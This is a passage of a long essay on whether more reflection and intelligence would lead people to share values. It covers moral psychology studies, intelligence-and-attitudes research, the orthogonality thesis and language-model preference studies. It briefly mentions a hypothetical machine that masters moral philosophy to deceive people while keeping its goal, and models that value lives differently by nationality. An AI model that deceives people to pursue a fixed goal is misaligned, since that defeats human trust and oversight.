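But the difference was small, with a correlation of only −0.17 between test scores and verdicts on the kissing. This implies that roughly 73% of the people who solved none of the problems condemned the kissing even in the imagined country, compared with roughly 53% of those who solved all three. About half of the most careful thinkers therefore kept the norm in its strictest form.

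The careful thinkers may also have been better at answering the question as asked. Royzman and colleagues suggest that people who do well on the test find it easier to set aside their own point of view and imagine a society with other rules. If so, some of those who did worse may have answered about their own country instead, and the two groups may differ less in their values than in how they handle a hypothetical. The paper suggests this could also explain much of the gap between richer and poorer people in Haidt's Brazilian and American study, though nobody in that study took the test.

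High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test may not reflect more than other people. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* presents evidence against the idea, implied by the test's name, that they feel drawn to the tempting answer and then overcome it. It suggests that any differences in how people think may be there from the start of a problem. A high scorer may never have felt that incest was very wrong, perhaps because they had thought it through years earlier or because nobody in their family talked about purity.

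*Bound Together for God and Country* (Reynolds, 2020) linked low reflection to stronger concern for loyalty, authority and purity, and through those concerns to religion and conservatism. The paper acknowledges that its results would also fit the opposite order, in which people's religion and politics shape their moral values. A child in a devout home might learn both to respect purity and not to question first answers, without either habit causing the other.

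If reflection changes values, it may change more than the ones critics dislike. In their review *Everyday Consequences of Analytic Thinking*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler report that analytic thinkers have less traditional moral values and rely less on disgust, but are also less cooperative and more self-interested. The link between reasoning and moral judgement also depends on the type of problem used to test reasoning. In *Not all who ponder count costs*, Byrd and Conway found that people who did well on arithmetic problems were more inclined to accept harming someone to prevent a greater harm. Those who did well on logical problems were more inclined both to weigh the consequences and to respect the rule against doing harm.

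### Hurrying people and slowing them down

American conservatives tend to care about loyalty, authority and purity as well as harm and fairness, while liberals care mainly about harm and fairness. Wright and Baril (2011), in *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions*, considered two explanations. Liberals might share conservatives' first reactions but override them by thinking. Or everyone might start with harm and fairness, and conservatives might use mental effort to build up the other concerns.

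In a study subtitled "Are we all liberals at heart?", researchers tired people with tasks that needed self-control or distracted them with a second task. Conservatives then gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which brought them closer to liberals. Liberals didn't shift towards conservatives.

This result is awkward for people who hope that purity norms would disappear, because extrapolation gives people more thought, not less. If conservatives care less about purity when they are tired, their concern for it takes effort, and further effort might strengthen it. A defender of the hopeful view could reply that the effort goes into rationalisation, like Fred's talk of protecting others, and that better thinking would expose this, but tiring people out can't show whether that reply is right.

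The effect may not exist. *Are We at All Liberal at Heart?* (Yılmaz, İşler and Doğruyol, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,275 people, some of whom had to answer under time pressure. The pressure worked as intended, but in the first experiment the researchers found no effect on how much people cared about any of the five moral foundations. They thought people might already have settled opinions on the familiar survey questions, so they added new stories to the second experiment, and again found no effect. Together, the experiments gave strong evidence that quick thinking doesn't change these concerns. However, they used time pressure, while Wright and Baril had used tiredness and distraction, so they didn't repeat the original study exactly.

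In *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*, Yilmaz and Saribay (2017) led people to think analytically and found that they cared more about harm and fairness, but no less about loyalty, authority and purity. Someone who becomes more compassionate may be less willing to enforce a purity norm on others, but would still hold it.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, came closer to extrapolation by giving people an argument as well as time to think. People read a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, much like that of Julie and Mark, and then an argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some got a strong argument, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding and that contraception had removed this danger. Others got a weak one, that more lovemaking would mean more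 love in the world. Some could answer at once, while others had to think for two minutes first.

The strong argument made people more accepting of incest than the weak one did, but only if they had time to think. This is what the hopeful view predicts. But the study had only 142 participants, drawn from Harvard's pool of volunteers, according to Sykora's Czech account of the experiment, *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*.

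Czech researchers then repeated the experiment in two preregistered studies with larger groups of students, reported in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022). Among 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. Among 717 students, the strong argument worked slightly better than the weak one, but thinking for two minutes didn't add to its effect. The paper concludes that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on who takes part and under what conditions.

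Paxton's group also reported that people who first solved the three trick problems were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The entry *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two failed attempts to reproduce the study's results, at least one of which had people solve the problems first. Solving these problems may not make people think harder about the moral question that follows.

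Thinking about the reasons for their choices doesn't always make people more permissive. In three experiments described in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), it made people more sensitive to moral norms but didn't affect how much they cared about consequences. The experiments didn't test purity norms, but they count against the common assumption that people who think harder will abandon moral rules and judge by consequences instead.

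### Years of philosophy

Philosophers have practised moral reasoning for years. Some argue that when ordinary people give unreliable answers to moral puzzles, this is no evidence that trained philosophers do too. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence. If they are right, we might take philosophers' judgements as a rough guide to what other people would think after years of reflection.

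In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Depending on the order, either 62% or 46% of them accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect.

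Three years later, the same researchers tried to give philosophers every chance to do better. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated sacrificing one person to stop a runaway boxcar from killing five, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one version, someone flips a switch that sends the boxcar down a side track, where it kills one person. In another, someone pushes a man into its path.

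People who saw the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who saw it after a more disturbing case rated it 4.2. Only 24% of those who saw the switch first rated pushing and switching as equally bad, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. Philosophers were no less affected by the order than the others, and the same was true of specialists in ethics and of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these puzzles.

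Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first puzzle, compared with 49 for the others. They judged it somewhat worse to push the man or drop him through a trapdoor, and were less likely to rate the two puzzles in a pair as equally bad. But the extra thought didn't reduce the effect of the order of the puzzles.

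Wording mattered even more. In another puzzle, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. When the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble, but only 32% did when they were worded in terms of how many would be saved. Some of these philosophers called themselves experts on this effect. The wording would be relevant if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", as they might reasonably do, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that experts should have known the numbers were meant to be exact, and that this reading doesn't explain why people answered differently when they had already seen a similar puzzle with the other wording.

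If experts' judgements depend on which puzzle comes first, we should worry about extrapolating Tomas in only one order. But the experiment is a limited guide to him, because order had its greatest effect on the switch case, which people rated near the middle of the scale. The average for pushing the man moved only between 5.5 and 5.2, and a firm conviction that a murderer should die might be as hard to shift. The 2015 study also did not find that order changed philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine of double effect, so their general principles may be steadier than the earlier results suggested.

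Philosophers' opinions on practical questions are another kind of evidence. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 75% accepted or leaned towards the view that capital punishment is impermissible, and about 18% took the opposite view. This doesn't show that reflection turns people against harsh punishment, because academics tend to be politically liberal whatever they study, and even a retributivist can oppose executions. Philosophers were almost evenly divided on eating meat, even after years of argument and with most of the relevant facts well known.

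### A class about meat

Surveys of philosophers can't separate the effects of studying philosophy from the traits of people who become philosophers. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem by assigning 1,332 students in four large university philosophy classes to one of two lessons. One group read an article about the ethics of eating meat, and the other read about giving to charity. Students could also watch a related video, and each group then discussed its topic for 50 minutes.

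After the lesson, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of the meat group's larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the lesson to 45% after it, while the charity group's share stayed at 52%. So the lesson seems to have changed what students did as well as what they said, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to please their teachers.

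In a later study by the same researchers, half of the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Those who saw it were no more likely than the others to say that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. So the video of the killing, which strengthened Tomas's wish for revenge, might matter less than it seemed, at least for people who have already read and discussed an argument.

This is good evidence that teaching can change moral judgements, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a value. The case against factory farming relies on the idea that it is wrong to cause great suffering without a good reason, which most students probably accepted before the class. They may just have learned that it applied to the meat they ate, much as Fred learned that the diamond was in the other box. To change Tomas's mind in the same way, a teacher would need to find something he already cared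 about that revenge would harm, such as his sons' safety. Even then, he might still think that the neighbour deserved to die.

The lesson also favoured one side of the argument. The comparison group read about charity, not a defence of eating meat. The study therefore shows that an argument can influence people who hear it, but not what they would think after hearing the best arguments on both sides. A class taught by Tomas's uncles might likewise make students more supportive of revenge.

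### Minutes and years

If Tomas reads a good argument against revenge and thinks about it for two minutes, he will probably spend most of that time remembering what he already believes. Over ten years, he might see how other feuds end, get to know the neighbour's children, and notice that he would never want his own sons to do what he is planning. He could return to the argument in different moods and discuss his objections with people who had heard them before. Brandt's therapy depends on this sort of repetition, and none of the laboratory experiments includes anything like it.

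Over ten years, Tomas might also grow tired, move to a city or marry someone who hates violence. If he no longer wanted revenge, we couldn't be sure that reflection was the reason. Short experiments avoid this problem because they change only one thing at a time, but the changes researchers see in them may not last until the next day. People may also give different answers to the same moral question on different occasions, even without any new arguments. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, notes that researchers have rarely measured how much this happens. Until they do, they can't easily tell whether reflection changed someone's answer or it would have changed anyway.

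When an experiment finds no effect, both sides can explain it. Goetz could say that the Czech students went on condemning incest because they valued the norm for its own sake, so no argument about contraception would change their minds. A defender of the hopeful view could say that two minutes was too short, that the argument was too weak, or that the students didn't believe the siblings were unharmed. The time-pressure experiments are just as hard to interpret. If people formed their views on purity years ago, hurrying them for a few seconds won't change their answers, whether or not those views rest on a mistake. An average can also stay the same while some people become more lenient and others stricter.

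Larger samples only partly solve this. With thousands of participants, researchers can be confident that a few seconds of extra thought has little effect on the average answer, but they can't say what a few years of it would do. They would learn more by varying how long people reflect and how many arguments they hear, then asking the same people again months later. If condemnation kept falling as people thought for longer, that would support the hopeful view. If it fell a little and then stopped, with many people still condemning the act after hearing an answer to each of their reasons, that would support Goetz.

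Defenders of the hopeful view would also have to say in advance how much reflection is enough. Otherwise they could respond to every failed test by saying that people needed more time to reflect.

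## Testing whether intelligence goes with shared values

Even after ten years of thinking, Tomas would have the same brain. Extrapolation, as Yudkowsky defines it, would also make him smarter. We can't make Tomas much smarter, but we can check whether smarter people care less about revenge or purity.

Some people who discuss AI expect intelligence and shared values to go together. They say the intelligent people they know are more moral than most, and suggest that unkind people lack intelligence. On this view, a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far kinder. Their impression of the people they know is weak evidence, because most groups think they are more moral than other groups, and plenty of ambitious, ruthless people are very intelligent.

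Surveys are better evidence, but a correlation between intelligence and values could have several causes. Intelligent people may reason better and notice that a disliked value rests on a mistake. They may instead tend to have another trait, such as a taste for unfamiliar ideas, that weakens the value without any reasoning. Or they may go to university and pick up the opinions of the people they meet there. The correlation supports the hopeful view only if better reasoning is the cause. If the cause is a taste for unfamiliar ideas, Tomas could become brilliant without acquiring that taste, and he might still want revenge. If the cause is the people he meets at university, he would only be adopting his classmates' opinions in place of his uncles'.

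### Bright children and liberal adults

Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale followed 7,070 British people born in 1970 and described the results in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008). At 30, those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 were more socially liberal, more opposed to racism and more in favour of women working. Their educational qualifications explained part of the link.

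Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues combined 67 studies of 84,017 people in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (2015). The average correlation between cognitive ability and right-wing social attitudes was −0.20, so more able people tended to hold these attitudes slightly less. Ability accounted for about 4% of the variation in attitudes. Across 23 studies of prejudice, the average correlation with ability was −0.19. The researchers found little sign that journals' preference for positive results had distorted these averages, though one correction reduced the correlation with right-wing attitudes to −0.15.

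The link was strongest for authoritarianism (−0.30) and weaker for conservatism (−0.13). Authoritarianism here means submitting to authority, following convention and being aggressive towards people who break with it. It therefore overlaps with purity norms and support for harsh punishment, but we can't tell from a high score whether someone wants to punish because offenders deserve it or because punishment keeps order.

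More intelligent people aren't more left-wing on every issue. According to Edwards and colleagues, whose own study is discussed later in this section, Jedinger and Burger (*Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, 2022) found a correlation of 0.07 between cognitive ability and conservative economic views. Some of the studies they reviewed linked verbal ability in the United States to opposition to regulation and redistribution, and found similar patterns among Swedish twins and Danish conscripts. Carl (2014) found that Americans with higher verbal ability were more socially liberal and more in favour of free markets.

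People who hope that intelligence removes bad values will probably like one half of this pattern more than the other. A socialist might say that intelligent people reject racism because they think clearly, but favour markets because they earn more. A libertarian might say that both opinions come from clear thinking. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Different groups to dislike

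Studies of prejudice usually ask about groups such as ethnic minorities and gay people. Brandt and Crawford suspected that this choice affected the result. Their 2016 paper, *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and a wider range of groups. Participants took a ten-word vocabulary test and rated how warmly they felt towards each group, from 0 to 100.

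People with high and low scores were about equally biased overall, but against different groups. Those with lower scores were colder towards groups that the public sees as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups whose members have little choice about belonging. Those with higher scores were colder towards conservative and conventional groups, and towards groups that people choose to join. PsyPost, a psychology news site, gives Christians, the military and big business as examples.

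This is a serious problem for the view that intelligence makes people kinder to everyone. One defence appears in a comment on Stewart-Williams in *Intelligence and Prejudice*, an online article about the study. People can leave a religion or an army but can't change the colour of their skin, so disliking someone for their race seems less reasonable than disliking them for a belief. If someone thinks fundamentalism does harm, a low rating for fundamentalists may just express that opinion.

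The defence works better for some ratings than for others, because a person can disapprove of a belief without feeling cold towards everyone who holds it. It also leaves room for much hostility. Someone who despises believers for a choice they made could think they deserve whatever happens to them, which is closer to retribution than to universal kindness. Brandt acknowledged to Medical Xpress (2016) that the study's vocabulary test is an incomplete measure of ability, and he wanted to see the findings repeated with other groups and tests.

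Intelligent people may also endorse a principle without accepting what follows from it. Wodtke (2016) found that white Americans with greater verbal ability expressed less prejudice against Black people and more support for racial equality in principle, but were no more likely than others to support a range of policies meant to achieve it. Some may have objected to the policies for unrelated reasons, or may have learned which opinions educated people are supposed to express.

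Onraet and colleagues doubt that such concealment explains the whole correlation between ability and prejudice. They point out that the questions are simple, that most people already know sounding prejudiced is unacceptable, and that the correlation also appears in young children, who often speak more freely.

### Reasoning, temperament or company

Onraet and colleagues found that right-wing attitudes had a correlation of −0.13 with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and −0.23 with vocabulary and general knowledge. This suggests that what people have learned matters more than how well they can reason from scratch, whereas we might expect the reverse if better reasoning were the main cause of the link between intelligence and values. Some of that learning could be information that corrects mistakes, as extrapolation requires, but people also learn values from the books and conversations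 that enlarge their vocabulary.

Temperament may also explain part of the difference. *The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence* reviews earlier research and reports that intelligence goes with openness to experience, a preference for novelty and variety. Open people also tend to be less authoritarian and less prejudiced. But the same review reports that agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation, is consistently unrelated to intelligence in adults. This counts against the claim that unkindness is a lack of intelligence. Intelligent people may be less worried by strangers and new customs without being any kinder to the people around them.

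Skill with emotions may also affect these attitudes. *The relationship between emotional abilities and right wing attitudes* (Ernst, 2023) describes research in which people who were worse at understanding and managing emotions tended to be more authoritarian and more accepting of hierarchies between groups. Some of these links were as strong as those with cognitive ability. If understanding emotions is what weakens authoritarian attitudes, making Tomas better at mathematics would do little to change his mind.

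The people someone spends time with could also affect their values more directly. Hodson and Busseri's *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* used two British surveys covering 15,874 people. Children with lower cognitive ability expressed more racism as adults, which the researchers linked to their more right-wing beliefs and to having less contact with people from other groups. Some people may therefore become less racist through more contact with other groups, without becoming more intelligent.

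Evidence is mixed on whether universities explain the link between intelligence and progressive values. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study that asked Americans about moral strictness from their teens into adulthood. At 17, more intelligent teenagers were no more progressive than others, and the link appeared only after college. This fits the idea that intelligent people acquire progressive values from the institutions they attend. But Onraet and colleagues had found that the negative correlation between intelligence and right-wing attitudes was strongest among adolescents, at −0.32. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the measures or samples differ in some important way.

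*Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* compares British siblings because they share much of their upbringing. Before that comparison, it reports that graduates' attitudes often change more than other people's between youth and adulthood, or change in the opposite direction. Education may be the reason, but graduates also get different jobs and move to different places.

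### Siblings and genes

In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (2024), Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues tried to separate ability from upbringing. They studied more than 300 Minnesota families, some with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32.

The researchers first compared siblings. For each standard deviation (15 points) of difference in IQ, the higher-scoring sibling was on average 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarian. The higher-scoring sibling also tended to be more socially liberal. Both links remained after the researchers allowed for income and years of education, so neither home background nor time at school seems to be the whole explanation.

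Edwards and colleagues then used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Each child inherits a random selection of their parents' variants, so one sibling may inherit more of those linked to high test scores by chance, regardless of their home. After allowing for the parents' polygenic scores, they still found that a higher genetic prediction of IQ went with less authoritarianism and more social liberalism.

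This is better evidence of a causal effect than an ordinary correlation, but it has several weaknesses. Only 82 pairs of biological siblings had complete data. In the main genetic comparison, the study had about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers assumed, so the effects it did detect are probably overestimated. None of the genetic results was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for education and income. The same variants may also make people more open to experience, in which case they could influence politics without making anyone reason better.

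Even if intelligence does affect what people believe, it needn't do so by helping them see the truth. Edwards and colleagues suggest that ability might change what is in a person's interest, or help them work out which beliefs are prestigious. They also found, unusually, that people with higher ability had more left-wing economic views. They speculate that intelligent people moved left on social questions and then adopted the economics of their new allies. They conclude that their data reveal "only what smart people choose to believe", which doesn't establish what is right to believe.

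Ability can also help people defend what they already think. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a small table of numbers to interpret. People who were good with numbers were more likely to read the table correctly when it was about a skin cream. When the same kind of table was about gun control, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

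The finding became well known, but it may not hold. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported that numerate people were no more prone to this bias than others. If they are right, there is one less reason to fear that greater ability would make Tomas and his neighbour disagree more, but that isn't evidence that the two would agree.

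### From the classroom to a superintelligence

Suppose a disliked value has a correlation of −0.2 with intelligence, and half of people with average intelligence hold it. We can work out what share of very intelligent people should hold it if we treat the value as a matter of degree and count someone as holding it when its strength passes a certain point.

Measure ability and the strength of the value in standard deviations, and set the point at zero. The predicted strength falls by 0.2 for each standard deviation of ability:

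strength = −0.2 × ability + individual variation

Ability explains 0.2², or 4%, of the variation in strength. The remaining individual variation has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.04), or about 0.98. For people three standard deviations above average in ability, with an IQ of about 145, the predicted strength is −0.6. Someone in this group still holds the value if their strength is more than 0.6 above that prediction, which is 0.6 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, about 27% of the group would be above that point.

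So a person who knows only that someone is in the top 0.14% for ability should lower their estimate from 50% to 27%. The estimate would be about 17% using the correlation for authoritarianism (−0.30) and about 35% using the one for conservatism (−0.13). None of these estimates is close to zero, even for a group this intelligent.

We can't reliably extend this line to a superintelligence. At ten standard deviations above average, an IQ of 250, the same formula leaves about 2% of people with the value, which would suggest that a superintelligence would almost certainly lack it. But nobody has an IQ of 250, so we can't check the prediction. Even 145 is near the limit of the evidence. Only about one person in 740 scores that high, which would be about eight people in Brandt and Crawford's sample, and a ten-word vocabulary test can't distinguish them from other people who know all ten words.

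The link between ability and rejecting the value could also change at levels of ability far below a superintelligence's. If able people lose the value because they go to university, extra ability should stop mattering after that. If they lose it because they find it easier to question tradition, the value could keep weakening as ability rises, or more able people could also question the arguments against it. The correlation varies a lot between studies, which suggests it may depend on the society people live in.

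Finally, the line compares different people, while extrapolation changes one person. If a pill raised Tomas's IQ by 45 points overnight, his brother would still be dead and he would still have the same uncles. A man born with that IQ might have left the district at 18 and never learned to admire avengers, so we could infer little from his opinion of revenge about how the pill would change Tomas's.

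### A moral Flynn effect

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, thinks that whole societies have already taken something like the pill. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend named the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker suggests there was also a "moral Flynn effect", in which people found it easier to step outside their own point of view as they got better at abstract reasoning, and this helped make them less violent and less prejudiced.

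Flynn told a story about his father that shows how this might work. Flynn and his brother asked their father how he would feel about his racial prejudices if he woke up black one morning. He replied that this was the stupidest thing they had ever said, because nobody had ever woken up black. A person who won't consider a hypothetical can't use it to test a principle. Tomas might likewise refuse to imagine that his brother had been the killer and the neighbour's brother the victim.

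But the correlations seem too weak to explain much moral change. In Gallup's polls, Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. At three points a decade, IQ would have risen by about 19 points over that period. Even if we use the correlation for authoritarianism, −0.30, and assume it is entirely causal, the same kind of calculation implies that this gain would have raised approval only from 4% to about 9%. The largest gains on intelligence tests were also in solving unfamiliar problems, an ability that Onraet and colleagues found less closely related to social attitudes than vocabulary and knowledge.

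Pinker can answer that after a few people work out that a prejudice is indefensible, others accept the conclusion without having to reason their way to it. That could explain a much larger change, but people can spread bad conclusions the same way. In the early twentieth century, many leading scientists supported eugenics, and their standing made it more respectable. To count the spread of an idea as moral learning, we need some reason to think the idea was right besides the intelligence of the people who started it.

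### Can any mind want anything?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is a reason not to expect intelligence by itself to produce good values. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. A machine could have extraordinary skill of this kind and use it only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

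The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Despite its name, it allows intelligence and values to be correlated among humans, whether at −0.2 or much more strongly. Bostrom thinks that all human minds form a small, fairly tight cluster among possible minds. Because people start with similar feelings, they might agree about revenge if they became more intelligent, even though a sand-counting machine would never come to agree with them.

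But humans share more than kindness. Bostrom suggests that an intelligent alien from a social species might well feel loyalty to its own group and resent free-riders. If evolution tends to give social animals these feelings, people might converge on something like revenge as well as on compassion.

Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If Tomas were more intelligent, he might realise that living in the city would weaken his wish for revenge, and stay at home to avoid this. But Bostrom makes an exception for agents with goals about their own goals, such as a wish to be more compassionate. Fred has such a goal, so greater intelligence would help him lose his hatred. Bostrom adds that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their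 values are.

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can object to the orthogonality thesis by arguing that an intelligent machine would discover moral truths and act on them, just as it would discover truths of mathematics and logic that nobody had programmed into it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it hard to believe that a machine could master all of human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use what it had learned to question its own goal. He also says that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people better.

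The second point doesn't follow. Education may improve people because they already have some sympathy for others, which new facts can extend to strangers or animals. The students who ate less meat after a philosophy class probably disliked suffering before they enrolled. A sand-counting machine has no such sympathy, so a class couldn't change its behavior in this way.

Bostrom replies to moral realists that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand moral truths. Parfit's imagined man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational in some deep sense and still plan very well. Realists can respond that a mind with general intelligence wouldn't lack the ability to understand moral truths. But reasoning can make a set of beliefs more consistent without making it true, and a false morality might be as consistent as the true one. In that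 case, an intelligent mind would need good starting points as well as good reasoning.

Even if the realists are right, their argument doesn't support the claim that the disliked values in particular would disappear. Michael Moore is a moral realist who defends retribution, and a superintelligence might discover that he is right.

### Do language models come to agree?

Language models let researchers study minds that aren't human. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models of different sizes to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and used the answers to estimate how much each model preferred one outcome to another. The more capable models chose more consistently, and their preferences were more alike. At first sight, this looks like the convergence the hopeful view predicts.

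The obvious objection is that developers train the models on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the internet, and then use similar methods to make them helpful and polite. A more capable model learns this material better, so we would expect capable models to resemble one another even if intelligence did not itself tend to produce particular values.

If the models' preferences are converging, they are converging on unwelcome ones as well as welcome ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models valued human lives differently depending on the person's nationality, which almost nobody had intended.

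The answers also may not reveal stable preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values models seem to express can change with how a question is presented. A model that has to choose between two outcomes may produce a preference it wouldn't show if it could decline.

A better test would start with models that had learned different values. Researchers could train one series of increasingly capable models on texts from honour cultures, in which avengers are heroes, and another on texts by pacifists, without adding any moral instruction. If the most capable models in both series came to agree about revenge, shared training could not explain the agreement. If each series only became better at defending its original values, the agreement that Mazeika and colleagues observed probably came from the training data.

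## Testing whether people who differ come to agree

Honour cultures and pacifist communities already exist, so we can compare them without training machines on their writings. We can ask whether people raised with opposite views of revenge have enough in common that they would come to agree if they knew more and thought better.

### The same parts in every brain

Yudkowsky gives a biological reason to expect this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose a mental ability needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each gene. The chance of having all six is one in a million, so the genes would almost never help anyone and natural selection would hardly favour them. Complicated abilities therefore have to evolve one gene at a time, each spreading after the ones it depends on are almost universal. As a result, everyone ends up with nearly the same mental machinery, apart from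 some differences between the sexes. Yudkowsky adds that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

If people's moral machinery is the same too, many moral disputes could come from mistakes. In Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. The philosopher Richard Chappell had objected that if "wrong" just means "forbidden by the speaker's own morality", Bob can't be mistaken and Sally isn't contradicting him. Yudkowsky answers that Bob can't see everything his morality implies. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or he may have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may still influence how he weighs the arguments, even though he has decided it shouldn't.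 Sally can argue with him because each expects that most people would agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments.

At most one of them can be right about that. Yudkowsky accepts that two people may have had different moralities all along, but he thinks this is an extreme thing to say about another human being.

The biological argument allows for continued disagreement, because people can have the same emotions but feel them to different degrees. Even if everyone can feel both pity and anger, pity may not win in everyone when the two conflict. Single genes can still vary from person to person, and many small variations add up. Vukasović and Bratko combined studies of twins, families and adoptees in 2015 and estimated that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in personality. McCullough and colleagues found in 2001 that less agreeable people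 tend to be more vengeful. Tomas and a gentler cousin might therefore hear the same arguments, feel the same emotions in different proportions, and reach different conclusions about the neighbour.

Psychopaths are the usual counterexample. They feel little guilt or concern for others, but they don't seem to lack moral information. "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care", a small Dutch study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser from 2010, found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

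Yudkowsky suggests that even a psychopath shares our morality if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. Some psychopaths might well take it, perhaps because they are lonely or keep ending up in prison. But one who took it only to stay out of prison would just be showing that he already valued freedom. One commenter on the essay thinks many ordinary people would take a pill that turned them into psychopaths if it had no social costs. Another asks whether Yudkowsky would also tell a gay man that, with full information, he would choose a pill to change his orientation. People can differ in what they want without being ill or misinformed.

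However, only around 1% of adults are psychopaths on the strictest measures, and CEV requires strong agreement, not unanimity. Psychopaths are also a poor model for most people who want revenge. Tomas wants to kill because he loved his brother, and a pill that made him care more about people might make him care more about his brother too.

### Foreign aid and the hijackers

The blogger Ozy wrote that they must be an "incomprehensible moral mutant" to conservatives, and that half the country was evil by Ozy's standards. Scott Alexander (2018) replied in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* that such differences usually shrink when we look at what people do.

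Alexander's example is foreign aid. Some people say a country should help only its own citizens, and others say foreigners count equally. But many people in the first group give money after a tsunami, and hardly anyone in the second wants to move the American health budget for the poor to clinics in Africa, where each dollar would do more. Alexander thinks both groups have some instinct to favour people close to them and some to help everyone, but each group makes a principle out of one instinct and dismisses the other as noise. He also points out that both American parties changed their views on immigration within about ten years, which is hard to explain if those views came from fixed and opposite values.

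Alexander extends the point to the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Someone with the same values as him might have done what they did, if he had believed that their version of Islam was true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising. We don't know whether this was true of the hijackers. By contrast, Alexander and a former girlfriend agreed on almost every political question, but they argued roughly a dozen times over whether it is good to create extra happy people and never got any closer. So we can learn little from the size of a political conflict about whether a difference in values lies behind it.

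This helps explain why people misjudge their enemies, but it supports convergence less than it seems to. If a nativist and a cosmopolitan each have both instincts, reflection could lead them to the same balance between the two, or it could strengthen each person's preference for one of them. And if a change in party politics can reverse someone's opinion, that opinion has a large spread in Yudkowsky's sense, so we can't say much about where it would end up.

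In a sequel, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), Alexander describes how a useful rule might become a value. People once had good reason to avoid partners who might carry syphilis, which infected about a tenth of city-dwellers in some periods before antibiotics. They couldn't test for it, so they felt disgust at promiscuity, explained the disgust with an invisible quality called purity, and finally valued purity even where nobody could catch anything. Similarly, a need to deter wrongdoers became anger, then the idea of desert, then the conviction that wrongdoers must suffer even if it prevents nothing. On this account, people who disagree about purity have stopped at different stages of the same process.

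The account is speculative as history, and we can't infer from it which way a better-informed person would move along the ladder. Alexander says that traditional communities understand the biology of disease as well as anyone and still value purity. He also imagines a retributivist who cheerfully admits that his wish to see murderers suffer is an obsolete rule misfiring, but who keeps the wish anyway.

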